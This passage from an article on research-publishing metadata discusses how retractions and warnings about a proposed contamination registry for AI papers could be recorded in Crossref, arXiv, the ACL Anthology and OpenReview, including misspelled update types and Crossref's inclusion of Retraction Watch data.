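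Agreeing on a list of terms would not be enough for programs to find every retraction. Tesseract Academy found 34 update types in Crossref's live data, including "retration" and "this_is_some_update_23". These errors affected only 365 of 475,593 records, but a program that searches for "retraction" would miss a paper marked "retration".

The systems that hold most AI papers are harder to use for this purpose. On arXiv, a registry's maintainers can't add a warning themselves and must rely on the paper's authors to do it. In the ACL Anthology, an erratum or revision could state all the details in words. It is unconfirmed whether arXiv or the ACL Anthology could store the separate fields in a form that other software can read. The same is true of OpenReview, where many machine-learning conferences manage submissions and publish reviews.

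Crossref has added Retraction Watch's data to its own records. According to Crossref, this was the first time it had added an outside organisation's data, and it labelled each entry with its source. It could add a contamination registry in the same way, so that a warning would not have to wait for a publisher to act. The registry would need staff to check the entries by hand, as Retraction Watch does, and to find the DOIs of the affected papers. Papers without a DOI would still need a warning on the site that hosts them.
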